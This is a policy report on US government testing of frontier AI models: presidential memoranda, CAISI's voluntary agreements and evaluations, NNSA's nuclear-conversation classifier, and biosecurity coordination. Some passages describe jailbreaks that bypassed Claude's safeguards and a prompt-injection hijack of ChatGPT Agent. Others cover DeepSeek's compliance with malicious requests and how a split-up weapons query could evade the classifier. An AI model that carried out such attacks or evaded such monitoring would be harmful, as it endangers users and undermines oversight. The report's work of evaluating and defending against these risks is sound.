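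It is less certain whether TRAINS has kept meeting since then. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, reports that White House officials told CAISI in June to stop publishing its model assessments. According to the article, CAISI was still evaluating models and coordinating with other agencies internally. Officials can continue a working group without a presidential directive, and no public order seems to have ended TRAINS.

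### One model's path through the system

While NSM-25 was in force, a developer planning to release a model could contact the institute and agree on access, but it did not have to. Even the institute's task of testing two models was "subject to private sector cooperation", so a developer's refusal would have ended the process.

The developer then gave the institute's testers a version of the model. NIST noted in its May 2026 release that developers often supplied models whose safeguards had been reduced or removed, which lets testers see what a model can do when safeguards don't block its answers. The testers used unclassified material to check whether the model could find software flaws, help with a toxin or pursue a harmful task without supervision. Staffing could limit this work. Biden conceded in NSM-25 that the government had a "shortfall of AI-relevant talent", and Hindustan Times reported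 that experts still considered CAISI underfunded in June 2026.

If a model did well on the cyber tasks and NNSA also wanted to test its nuclear knowledge, both the NSA and NNSA would need to use it in a classified setting. The developer would have to give them the model's weights or find another secure form of access, and any engineer it sent to help would need a security clearance. Biden had told the Energy Department to create technical and legal tools for moving models quickly and securely to its test facilities, which suggests that the department did not yet have adequate ones. NNSA's 30-day limit began only when the model was available at the right classification level, so it did not include time spent on the transfer.

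The process could have been too slow even if everyone met their deadlines. NNSA had 30 days to evaluate the model and another 30 to send the results to the institute. If the model reached NNSA four weeks after the developer's first call, the results could have arrived on day 88, four days after the planned release. The agencies could have worked faster, but nobody had the power to make the developer wait.

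Secrecy could also have kept the findings from the developer. The duty to share results was subject to the rules on classified information, and some nuclear results involve restricted data, the legal category for information on nuclear weapons and materials under the Atomic Energy Act. The institute might have received only a general conclusion. The developer's engineers might then have learned that the model was dangerous on some topic but not which of its answers were correct. They could have blocked the whole topic, which would have hindered legitimate scientists, or tried a narrower fix and sent the model back for another test. Giving a few of the developer's staff security clearances would help, but they still could not explain the problem to colleagues without clearance.

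NNSA later tried to avoid part of this problem in its work with Anthropic. For biological weapons, the process was shorter because officials were still planning how to run classified tests. The developer would have received the institute's unclassified findings in the meantime.

### What Trump ordered in NSPM-11

Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026, three days after EO 14409. Section 3(f) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds and replaces NSM-25 "and associated guidance", ending the presidential instruction to divide testing by type of danger.

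In its fact sheet, the White House accused NSM-25 of burdening agencies with "ideological mandates" and leaving them dependent on single vendors. The complaint about mandates has some basis in the text, because Biden asked the institute to test for discrimination, bias and threats to civil liberties where appropriate. The complaint about vendors has less basis, because Biden also told officials to propose buying rules that would give the government a wide range of AI systems and keep the market competitive. Agencies may still have grown more dependent on single vendors in practice.

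Most of NSPM-11 is about adopting AI. Trump told defence and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced frontier models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay". The agencies had 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to change their buying procedures so they could quickly take on new models from several vendors. White House officials had until 3 September to plan access to computing power, including high-security facilities and a test range for national security uses of AI. By the same date, the Secretary of War had to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, and a classified annex was due.

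Trump's 2026 memorandum requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can, without the government's approval, disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that the armed forces depend on. This is a demanding condition for a model that runs on its developer's servers, since the developer can normally update it or switch it off. Agencies must also, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, though an agency head can waive this requirement for up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) expects agencies to turn the policies into contract requirements.

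The security provisions gave the Secretary of War, the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the Director of the NSA 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies through the NSA's AI Security Center. These partnerships could include sharing threat intelligence, joint red-team exercises, help with vetting staff, and better physical and cyber security for data centres. One stated aim was to stop malicious distillation, in which an attacker trains a copy of a model on large numbers of its answers. The Congressional Research Service describes this work as support for the aims of EO 14409. The center, whose main task in 2024 had been to test what models could do to computer networks, now also had to help protect the models and the buildings that house them.

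Trump addressed the memorandum to fifteen officials, including the heads of State, the Treasury, Defense, Justice, Energy, Homeland Security, the CIA and the FBI. His list does not include the Secretaries of Commerce and of Health and Human Services, who were both on Biden's, and the text does not mention CAISI. It is unclear whether agencies met the September and October deadlines, and some of the results would be classified.

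### Who speaks to the companies

Under NSM-25, a developer that wanted the government to test its model had one main office to contact. Trump's memorandum does not designate one. Four officials share the task of forming partnerships, and agencies must coordinate their approaches to industry only "when practicable". NIST stated in May 2026 that the Secretary of Commerce had made CAISI industry's primary contact for testing commercial AI, but the defence and intelligence agencies do not answer to Commerce.

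The NSA soon approached developers itself. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said at an event in August 2026 that the agency was talking to companies and wanted access to "all the models", according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*. The talks were tied to the voluntary testing under EO 14409. The NSA has a key role in that testing, according to DiMolfetta (2026), *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. Kosiba did not name the companies or confirm that any had given the agency an unreleased model. ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* reports that the CIA opened an Office of Corporate Partnerships as its own single point of contact for industry, and that by September it had dealt with Amazon, Google, Dell and SpaceX.

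Direct contact lets NSA staff discuss a cyber finding with a company's cleared engineers without passing it through a civilian office that may not be allowed to read it. But a developer may now have to answer similar questions from several agencies, and it is less clear whose advice it should follow if they disagree. The roles of buyer and tester also overlap more. NSM-25 kept the institute out of judging whether an AI system suited the government's own national security work, whereas the NSA wants to use the best models as well as test them. Because the NSA breaks into foreign networks, it may see a model's hacking ability as a reason to acquire it.

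In September, *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026) reported that the NSA had also begun replacing its directorates with five "mission centers", including one for AI and one for cybersecurity. According to ExecutiveBiz, the new structure was due to be fully working in January 2027. It was not clear from these reports where the AI Security Center would fit, so companies could find their contacts moving just as the new partnerships were starting.

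### Testing and adoption

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change of memorandum as a move from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first". That is broadly right, but Biden's officials were not opposed to speed. The Decoder reported that when Biden issued NSM-25, his national security advisor, Jake Sullivan, said the United States had to deploy AI in national security faster than its rivals. He argued that testing would help, and compared it to early railway safety standards, which let trains run faster because people could rely on them.

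NSPM-11 still calls for a good deal of testing, but for a different purpose than NSM-25. Agencies must check that the systems they adopt are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The Director of National Intelligence and the NSA, acting on behalf of the Secretary of War, had 120 days to submit standard methods for these checks. The tests can show whether an analyst or a commander can depend on a model. They are less useful for showing whether it would help an outsider make a nerve agent, which was a central concern of the tests in NSM-25.

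There is a good case for the new emphasis. The armed forces and intelligence agencies depend on AI that private companies design and run, and Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, sees managing this dependence as the memorandum's purpose. A government that never uses the newest models will also struggle to understand them. Nguyen suggests this in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, where he describes officials as only now working out what the dependence means.

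Critics are more worried about what happens to the rules that accompanied NSM-25. Biden had required a framework that banned some government uses of AI and set minimum safeguards for others, with a yearly inventory of high-impact systems. Trump ordered a new policy on the use of AI in national security systems and kept general commitments to civil liberties and privacy. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) calls these commitments lip service. NSPM-11 itself does not list prohibited uses or require an inventory, so whether such rules continue depends largely on the new policy.

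The clearest loss in protecting the public from the dangers of commercial models concerns biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. EO 14409 provides for a classified cyber benchmark, but the public text of NSPM-11 does not mention these weapons or name an agency to test commercial models for them. CAISI and the Energy Department can continue such tests under their own mandates and their agreements with developers. But unless the classified annex assigns the work, NSPM-11 does not make any agency answerable to the president if the tests stop.

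## The Center for AI Standards and Innovation and its testing agreements with developers

CAISI could keep testing commercial models after Trump replaced NSM-25 because its access comes from agreements with developers. It signed the first of these when it was the US AI Safety Institute. The Biden administration announced the institute on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed EO 14110, and the Commerce Department set it up inside NIST. The order did not name the institute, but the institute took on much of the testing guidance that the order required from NIST.

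NIST, which sets measurement standards and has no regulatory power, houses an office concerned with weapons and cyberattacks. NIST could start at once, whereas a new regulator would have needed an act of Congress. Many companies also already knew how NIST worked, because it had consulted industry at length before publishing a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in January 2023. Its lack of regulatory power was also an advantage, because a developer takes less of a risk in showing an unreleased model to an agency that cannot punish it for the results.

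### From safety institute to standards center

Howard Lutnick, Trump's Secretary of Commerce, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on 3 June 2025. He complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The center kept the voluntary agreements and the tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. Lutnick also told it to compare American AI with that of foreign rivals, to look for back doors and other hidden behaviour in foreign models, and to resist foreign rules that he considered burdensome for American companies.

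The White House gave CAISI more work in America's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, which Trump had called for in EO 14179. The plan recommends policies but lacks the legal force of an order. It recommended that CAISI work with developers and with agencies that have expertise in weapons and cyberattacks to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. It also recommended that CAISI examine Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and help federal agencies evaluate the AI they use.

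CAISI took up the last of these tasks in March 2026 through a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's buying. Smith (2026) reports in *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation* that CAISI agreed to supply measurement methods for USAi, a platform on which agencies try out AI tools, and guidelines for assessing a tool before and after an agency adopts it. This is ordinary work for a standards agency, but it adds to the duties of a small staff whose scarcest skill is testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities.

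### What the agreements provide

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements in August 2024. Each company agreed to let NIST test its major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service. The agreements also provided for joint research on evaluation and ways to reduce risks. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST, it had by then renegotiated the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan. Meta, another large American developer, was not among the five companies.

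Testing a model before release lets the developer fix problems before the public can exploit them. A model's risks can change after release, so continued access matters too. The developer may connect the model to a web browser or other software, and users may discover new jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing or disguising a request to get past the model's safeguards. The 2026 agreements also support tests in classified settings, although they cannot give CAISI the classified knowledge held by other agencies.

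By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, according to NIST. It has published only a handful. Confidentiality protects developers' trade secrets and keeps attackers from learning about unfixed flaws, but it also hides how often CAISI finds a serious problem and whether developers act on its advice. The Congressional Research Service noted that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing. Later in May, the Commerce Department removed the description of the three new agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

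The full texts of the agreements do not seem to be public, so outsiders cannot tell how much notice a party must give before withdrawing. In practice, a developer could probably leave by no longer supplying models, since no federal statute requires it to submit them. CAISI could also stop testing. The renegotiation shows that a new administration can change the terms without ending the agreements. Developers stay mainly because the tests are useful to them, because leaving could hurt their reputations, and because they worry that Congress might replace a failed voluntary system with a compulsory one.

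### What the tests of American models found

The first published results came from joint tests with the UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. In late 2024, the two institutes conducted pre-release tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. They tested each model's abilities in cyberattack, biology and software development, and compared it with earlier models.

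The American institute tested o1's cyber abilities on 40 public challenges in which a model must break into a system or a cipher to find a hidden string of text. The model solved 45% of them, four more challenges than the best earlier model in the comparison, which solved 35%. With so few tasks, that is weak evidence of a general advance, but o1 also solved three cryptography challenges that none of the other models had solved. In the Claude tests, the American testers used jailbreaks that were already public to get past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. The institutes published their reports some weeks after the companies released the models. The reports do not seem to record any change that either company made in response.

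The evidence that developers respond to test findings is better for 2025. That September, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product in which a model operates a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI's testers combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. The combined attack worked about half the time and would have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The same year, Anthropic redesigned part of its protection against biological misuse after British and American testers found a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request.

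These cases show that voluntary testing can work when a flaw is specific and cheap to repair. A finding that a model is dangerous as a whole would be harder to act on, because the developer might have to delay a valuable product. The public record for 2026 is thinner. Transformer points out that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported problems in confidence, but the lack of published findings leaves it with little to show Congress when it asks for money.

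### The evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI has published more about Chinese models than any others. Their developers often release the weights, so CAISI can download a model and test it without an agreement. In September 2025 it published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with several American ones. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times more likely to follow an attacker's hidden instructions. In a later evaluation, NIST plotted a "CCP alignment score", a measure of agreement with the Chinese Communist Party, for Kimi K2 Thinking and other models including OpenAI's GPT-5.

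NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) gives the most detailed account of CAISI's methods. CAISI ran the model on rented cloud computers with DeepSeek's recommended settings. It first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to rule out a faulty set-up, then used nine benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, in five fields. It had committed to the full set in advance, which kept it from choosing benchmarks by their results. The table gives the share of tasks each model solved on seven of the nine.

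| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyberattack challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% (partly estimated) |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing software | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| PortBench (not public) | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | no result | 46% |
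| FrontierScience | Scientific reasoning | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro came close to the American models on the public science and mathematics tests but fell well behind on the two tests its developer could not easily have seen. It trailed Anthropic's Opus 4.6 by five percentage points on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software test, and by 16 on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and kept private. The gap may be wider on PortBench because the model was trained on the public tasks or similar ones, or because PortBench requires different skills.

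To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. The method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each task so that together they best explain who solved what:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(capability − difficulty))

CAISI put model capability on a scale where 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of solving a task. A model whose capability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve half the time, Opus 4.6 would have about a 76% chance of success and GPT-5.5 about 93%. GPT-5.4 mini scored 749, but its margin of error overlaps with DeepSeek V4 Pro's, so the two are hard to rank.

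CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier and performed much like GPT-5. DeepSeek's own figures had put it level with models released only two months earlier. Of the American models, only GPT-5.4 mini was similar enough in ability and price for a fair cost comparison, and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run on five of seven benchmarks.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* argues that the center probably has a political agenda. It also notes that an independent index from the company Artificial Analysis shows a fairly steady gap between the two countries, while CAISI's chart shows a widening one. The evaluation's text claims only a lag of roughly eight months, which is compatible with a steady gap. A more important issue is that CAISI weighted the five fields equally, so a single cyber benchmark, on which DeepSeek's score was partly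 an estimate, had as much influence as three mathematics tests combined. Another evaluator could reasonably weight the fields differently and find a smaller lag. Because CAISI published its scores and formula, outsiders can make this kind of criticism, which they could not make of a classified test.

White House officials reportedly told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing its assessments, but on 23 July the center released NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One of its tests was ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. A model gets partial credit for each stage of turning a flaw into a working attack. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US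 models by a wide margin*, while Kimi K3 averaged 32.2% and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, averaged 24.4%. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

The other test simulated an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The simulated company had no defenders, so a real attack would be harder. The institutes had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, but Kimi K3 helped with the attacks as released. That result is more troubling for the public because Moonshot can add safeguards to its own service but not to copies of the weights that other people have downloaded.

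### Money, staff and leadership

Congress gives CAISI very little money. The Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget. Transformer's figure for 2026 is about $15 million, which includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal fund for modernising technology. Transformer estimates that the UK institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. Both accounts imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. A loan is a poor basis for hiring permanent staff, and the Associated Press reported in November 2026 that people had been leaving.

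The center has well-regarded specialists. Its head of AI safety in mid-2026 was Paul Christiano, who had led work at OpenAI on making models behave as their developers intend. The center has had more trouble keeping a director. In April 2026, while the administration was in a dispute with Anthropic, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former researcher at the company, four days after he started. The Washington Post reported that officials had only then realised he had worked there, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*.

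Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, replaced Burns and resigned in July. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) cites an official who indicated that the department had always regarded the appointment as temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head and still held both posts in November. An acting head who also runs NIST has less time to argue for the center, and developers may wonder whether one director's promises will bind the next.

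By November 2026 the center had also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with EO 14434. More importantly, the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Both could happen, but an informal arrangement leaves little record of who changed a finding, so outsiders would struggle to check whether the critics were right.

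### Proposals to give it a statute

Congress has not written CAISI's testing role into law, so a Secretary of Commerce can rename the center, change its tasks or move its staff. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has called for making it a permanent unit of NIST. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee considered in late June 2026, would do so and raise its funding to $20 million. According to Transformer, some members wanted more funding, but a House rule barred them from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. The bill also calls for a study of whether to move the center out of NIST and give it more authority.

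Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted the larger Great American AI Act. It would authorise $100 million and make CAISI a separate office of the Commerce Department. CAISI would license private auditors, and frontier developers would have to hire one, though they could ignore the auditor's recommendations. The draft would also limit state AI laws more broadly than most Democrats would accept, so it had little chance of passing intact. Neither proposal seems to have become law by late 2026.

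A statute would make CAISI harder to abolish and might help it recruit, but it would not by itself improve the center's access to models. The smaller bill mostly confirms what CAISI already does, and a developer could still refuse a test or reject CAISI's advice. To improve that access, Congress would have to require testing, as the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would for certain models, according to the Congressional Research Service.

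### The argument over a civilian hub

Supporters of CAISI point to the trust it has built with developers. Five developers have agreed to give it unreleased models, and OpenAI has urged policymakers to give it more money and support. A weak tester would also be convenient for the companies it tests, so their support doesn't prove that the testing is good. But because CAISI is outside the intelligence agencies, it has no reason to keep a flaw secret for use against foreign networks. It can also publish its methods so that universities and other governments can check them and companies can use them. Independent testing firms do some of the same work, but a developer can limit their access or stop hiring them.

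Critics who want a stronger tester accept most of this but say CAISI has too little influence. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI, which is part of that department, seems to have tested the technology days earlier, but Transformer found that the results had little effect on the decision. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* notes that the White House listed the Commerce Department, but not CAISI, as a participant in Gold Eagle, its new programme for coordinating reports of software flaws. The reported order to stop publishing removes much of the advantage a civilian office has over an intelligence agency.

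More money would help with some of these problems by paying for engineers, computing power and staff with security clearances, though clearances take time and the most sensitive knowledge would remain with the NSA and the weapons laboratories. It would not make the White House pay attention to the center. The UK institute also lacks regulatory powers but works closely with the rest of its government, so formal authority is only part of the difference between the two.

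This background helps explain why Trump gave NIST only a consulting role in EO 14409, although CAISI already had agreements and experience. The order addresses only cyberattacks and uses a classified benchmark to determine which models it covers. The NSA has the secret knowledge of attacks that such a benchmark needs, and its workforce is already cleared. The NSA director therefore decides which models the order covers, while Commerce takes part in the benchmarking, according to Business Standard.

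Politics probably mattered too. Officials were drafting the order in the weeks after the White House removed CAISI's director, and the center had nobody with the standing of a cabinet member or an intelligence chief to argue for it. The administration does not seem to have published its reasons, so the political explanation is an inference. The technical case for the NSA is much weaker outside cybersecurity. A model that helps someone grow a pathogen could score poorly on a cyber benchmark, and nothing in the order would then send it to the government's biologists for review.

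## Biological and nuclear risk: the agencies that hold the expertise

The National Nuclear Security Administration oversees the U.S. laboratories that design nuclear warheads, and the Energy Department controls what outsiders may learn about the work, so a developer worried about its model's nuclear answers knows whom to call. No agency has a comparable role in biology. University laboratories and vaccine companies use much of the knowledge needed to make a dangerous pathogen, and a good deal of it is published in journals. At least six federal bodies have some responsibility for preventing its misuse. A developer worried about biological answers can call several of them, but none can speak for the others.

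### Why a company cannot build the nuclear test alone

Under the Atomic Energy Act, information on the design of nuclear weapons is restricted data from the moment it exists, even if a private person worked it out. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Only people with a clearance and an official need for it may receive it, and passing it on can be a crime. It is unclear how far the rule extends. In 1979 the government won a temporary court order against *The Progressive*, a magazine whose writer had pieced together an account of the hydrogen bomb from unclassified material. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no appeals court ruled on the rule's limits.

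A company can lawfully do part of the testing by taking questions from open textbooks and checking the model's answers against open literature. But a full test needs an answer key, and for the hardest steps in weapon design the key is restricted data. Without it, the company's testers cannot tell a working design from one that only sounds plausible. Hiring a retired weapons designer would not solve the problem, because the designer could not lawfully write down the key for uncleared colleagues. If the model did produce a correct answer, the company might have a transcript containing restricted data on an ordinary server.

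### The classifier that NNSA and Anthropic built

NNSA began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The pilot, which the two planned to run until February 2025, also covered the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Neither has published what the testers found about the models' knowledge.

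In August 2025, Anthropic announced a product of this work, a separate AI system called a classifier that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmful and benign. After a year of red-teaming, NNSA wrote a list of indicators that distinguish an interest in weapons from an interest in nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it.

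Anthropic's staff used the list to build the classifier. They then generated synthetic test prompts, some harmful and some benign, ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked the labels. Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the cycle. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the company generated more than 300 prompts and used these instead of real conversations to protect its users' privacy. Synthetic prompts also let NNSA check the classifier without revealing secrets.

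The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. The other 5.2% were harmful prompts that it labelled as benign, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) makes clear. Overall, it labelled 96.2% of the prompts correctly. These figures also reveal the make-up of the test. All the errors were missed harmful prompts, so:

share of harmful prompts = 3.8% ÷ 5.2% ≈ 73%

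With about 300 prompts, that means roughly 220 were harmful, of which the classifier missed 11 or 12. Only about 80 were benign, which is a small sample for establishing that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of benign prompts would still flag none of 80 about 45% of the time.

On a real service, a 1% error rate would produce mostly false alarms, because almost everyone who asks about nuclear subjects has an innocent reason. If 100,000 people discussed them in a month and ten wanted a weapon, Anthropic would receive about 1,000 false alarms and nine or ten real ones. The classifier did raise false alarms when the company ran it on a share of its real traffic. During a period of tension in the Middle East, it flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, then identified them as harmless.

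The detection rate is harder to check outside the laboratory, because Anthropic can review the conversations that the classifier flags but cannot count the dangerous ones it misses. The company reports that the classifier caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. That is encouraging, but they were using deliberately alarming prompts. Someone who split a weapons question into routine engineering questions over several weeks would be harder to detect, and the published figures do not cover that case. The test also measured agreement with NNSA's list, so if the agency left out an indicator because it was too secret to share, the test probably did not include prompts that depended on it.

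Anthropic planned to share the approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar classifiers with NNSA. Participation is voluntary, and it is unclear how many developers have done so.

### Who does what in biology

Biological tests are difficult for a different reason. Many of the correct answers are public, but knowing them is not enough to make a pathogen. Someone still has to grow and handle it, and written instructions leave out much of what an experienced laboratory worker knows. In a 2025 trial, novices attempted laboratory work with help from AI models. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological dangers, and the research organisation RAND later analysed the transcripts, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. They found that the models often gave wrong advice, so a lack of hands-on skill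 was not the only thing holding the novices back. Models have improved since, and no comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared.

Judging the risk therefore requires experts in pathogens, attacker behavior and model testing, and these experts work in different departments.

| Body | Biological work | Part in AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) | Public health, medical research funding and, with the Agriculture Department, control of dangerous pathogens | Keeps the list of approved DNA suppliers; its National Institutes of Health joined TRAINS |
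| Department of Homeland Security | Assessment of biological and chemical threats | Wrote the 2024 study of AI and weapons of mass destruction |
| Energy Department's national laboratories | Biological research, high-performance computing and secure facilities | Provide specialists and can host classified work |
| Defense Department | Protection of the armed forces against biological weapons | Uses AI to design medical defences |
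| CAISI, Commerce Department | None of its own | Tests models under voluntary agreements |
| Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), White House | Research policy across agencies | Writes the DNA screening policy and convenes officials on biology and AI |

NSM-25 gave CAISI the unclassified biological tests and left the classified ones without a permanent lead. Since Trump replaced it, no public directive has divided this work, so coordination depends more on the White House, which now has less capacity for it. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*, which relays Washington Post reporting, around 30 people coordinated agencies and advised senior officials on biological security at the end of Biden's term. The Trump administration cut the team, and at times nobody in the White House worked only on biosecurity.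 It also broke up parts of Homeland Security and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that dealt with biological threats.

The administration has since rebuilt some of this. It reopened the White House pandemic office in spring 2026, after an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. OpenAI held several briefings on biological risk for the White House and about six agencies. But by August the White House was relying on a small group that included a junior fellow without access to classified information, a part-time RAND employee, two CIA employees and an Air Force physician, according to UNN's *Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons*. A White House official told the Washington Post that the administration had been developing policy for more than a year and was strengthening Biden-era rules that it considered too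 limited.

### What Homeland Security recommended in 2024

The government's main public study of the subject resulted from EO 14110. Digital Policy Alert records that Homeland Security's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office completed it on 29 April 2024, and Axios' *DHS* (2024) reports that the department released the findings in June. The department's staff drew on specialists from the Energy Department, AI companies, universities and outside testing firms, according to CDO Magazine's *DHS Report Highlights AI’s Ability to Amplify Biochemical and Nuclear Threats* (2024).

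The office concluded that AI could help attackers use chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could also help defenders stop them. Attackers still needed access to a laboratory, but Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) reports that cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers, might let someone develop parts of a weapon without attracting attention. The office also found that developers already tested their own models for these dangers but used different methods, which makes their results hard to compare.

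Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the office, discussed two of the recommendations in GZERO's *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat*. One was to let people report dangerous findings to the government without fear of prosecution. Without that protection, a tester who gets a model to explain how to make a toxin may find it safest to delete the output and tell nobody, because it looks like evidence of a crime. The other was to write guidelines for sensitive scientific data. Biology has no general equivalent of restricted data, so a laboratory can often publish results that would help train a dangerous model.

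The government could start on both ideas without creating a new regulator, though a firm promise not to prosecute would need the Justice Department's involvement. Both ideas also needed an office to pursue them, and the later reorganisation left the department less able to do so.

### Screening DNA orders

The longest-running attempt to coordinate agencies on biological risk concerns the sale of synthetic nucleic acids (DNA and RNA). Customers can send a supplier a sequence as a text file and receive the molecule by post, or make it in their own laboratory with a benchtop synthesiser. An AI model can give a user a dangerous sequence, but the user still has to obtain the molecule, so a check at that step can stop an attack whichever model the attacker used.

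The government first published screening guidance in 2010, as voluntary best practice. HHS revised it in 2023, and EO 14110 made screening a condition of federal research funding, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). OSTP issued the resulting framework on 29 April 2024. It required recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines from suppliers that followed the screening rules, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the HHS preparedness office. The government relied mainly on suppliers to attest that they complied.

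Trump signed EO 14292, on the safety and security of biological research, on 5 May 2025. The order required OSTP to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, by 3 August 2025. OSTP missed that deadline. More than 400 days after Trump signed the order, Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, wrote to OSTP asking for an explanation (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026).

The delay left suppliers facing a wider screening requirement without the guidance they needed. Under the old framework, a broader definition of dangerous sequences would take effect on 13 October 2026, after an interagency group had reviewed the science, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Suppliers would then have to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they do not resemble anything on a government list. This matters for AI because a model can design a protein that works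 like a known toxin but has a different sequence. Eleven days before the change, the guidance had still not appeared (Ram, 2026, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*).

The White House published a replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6), on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security.

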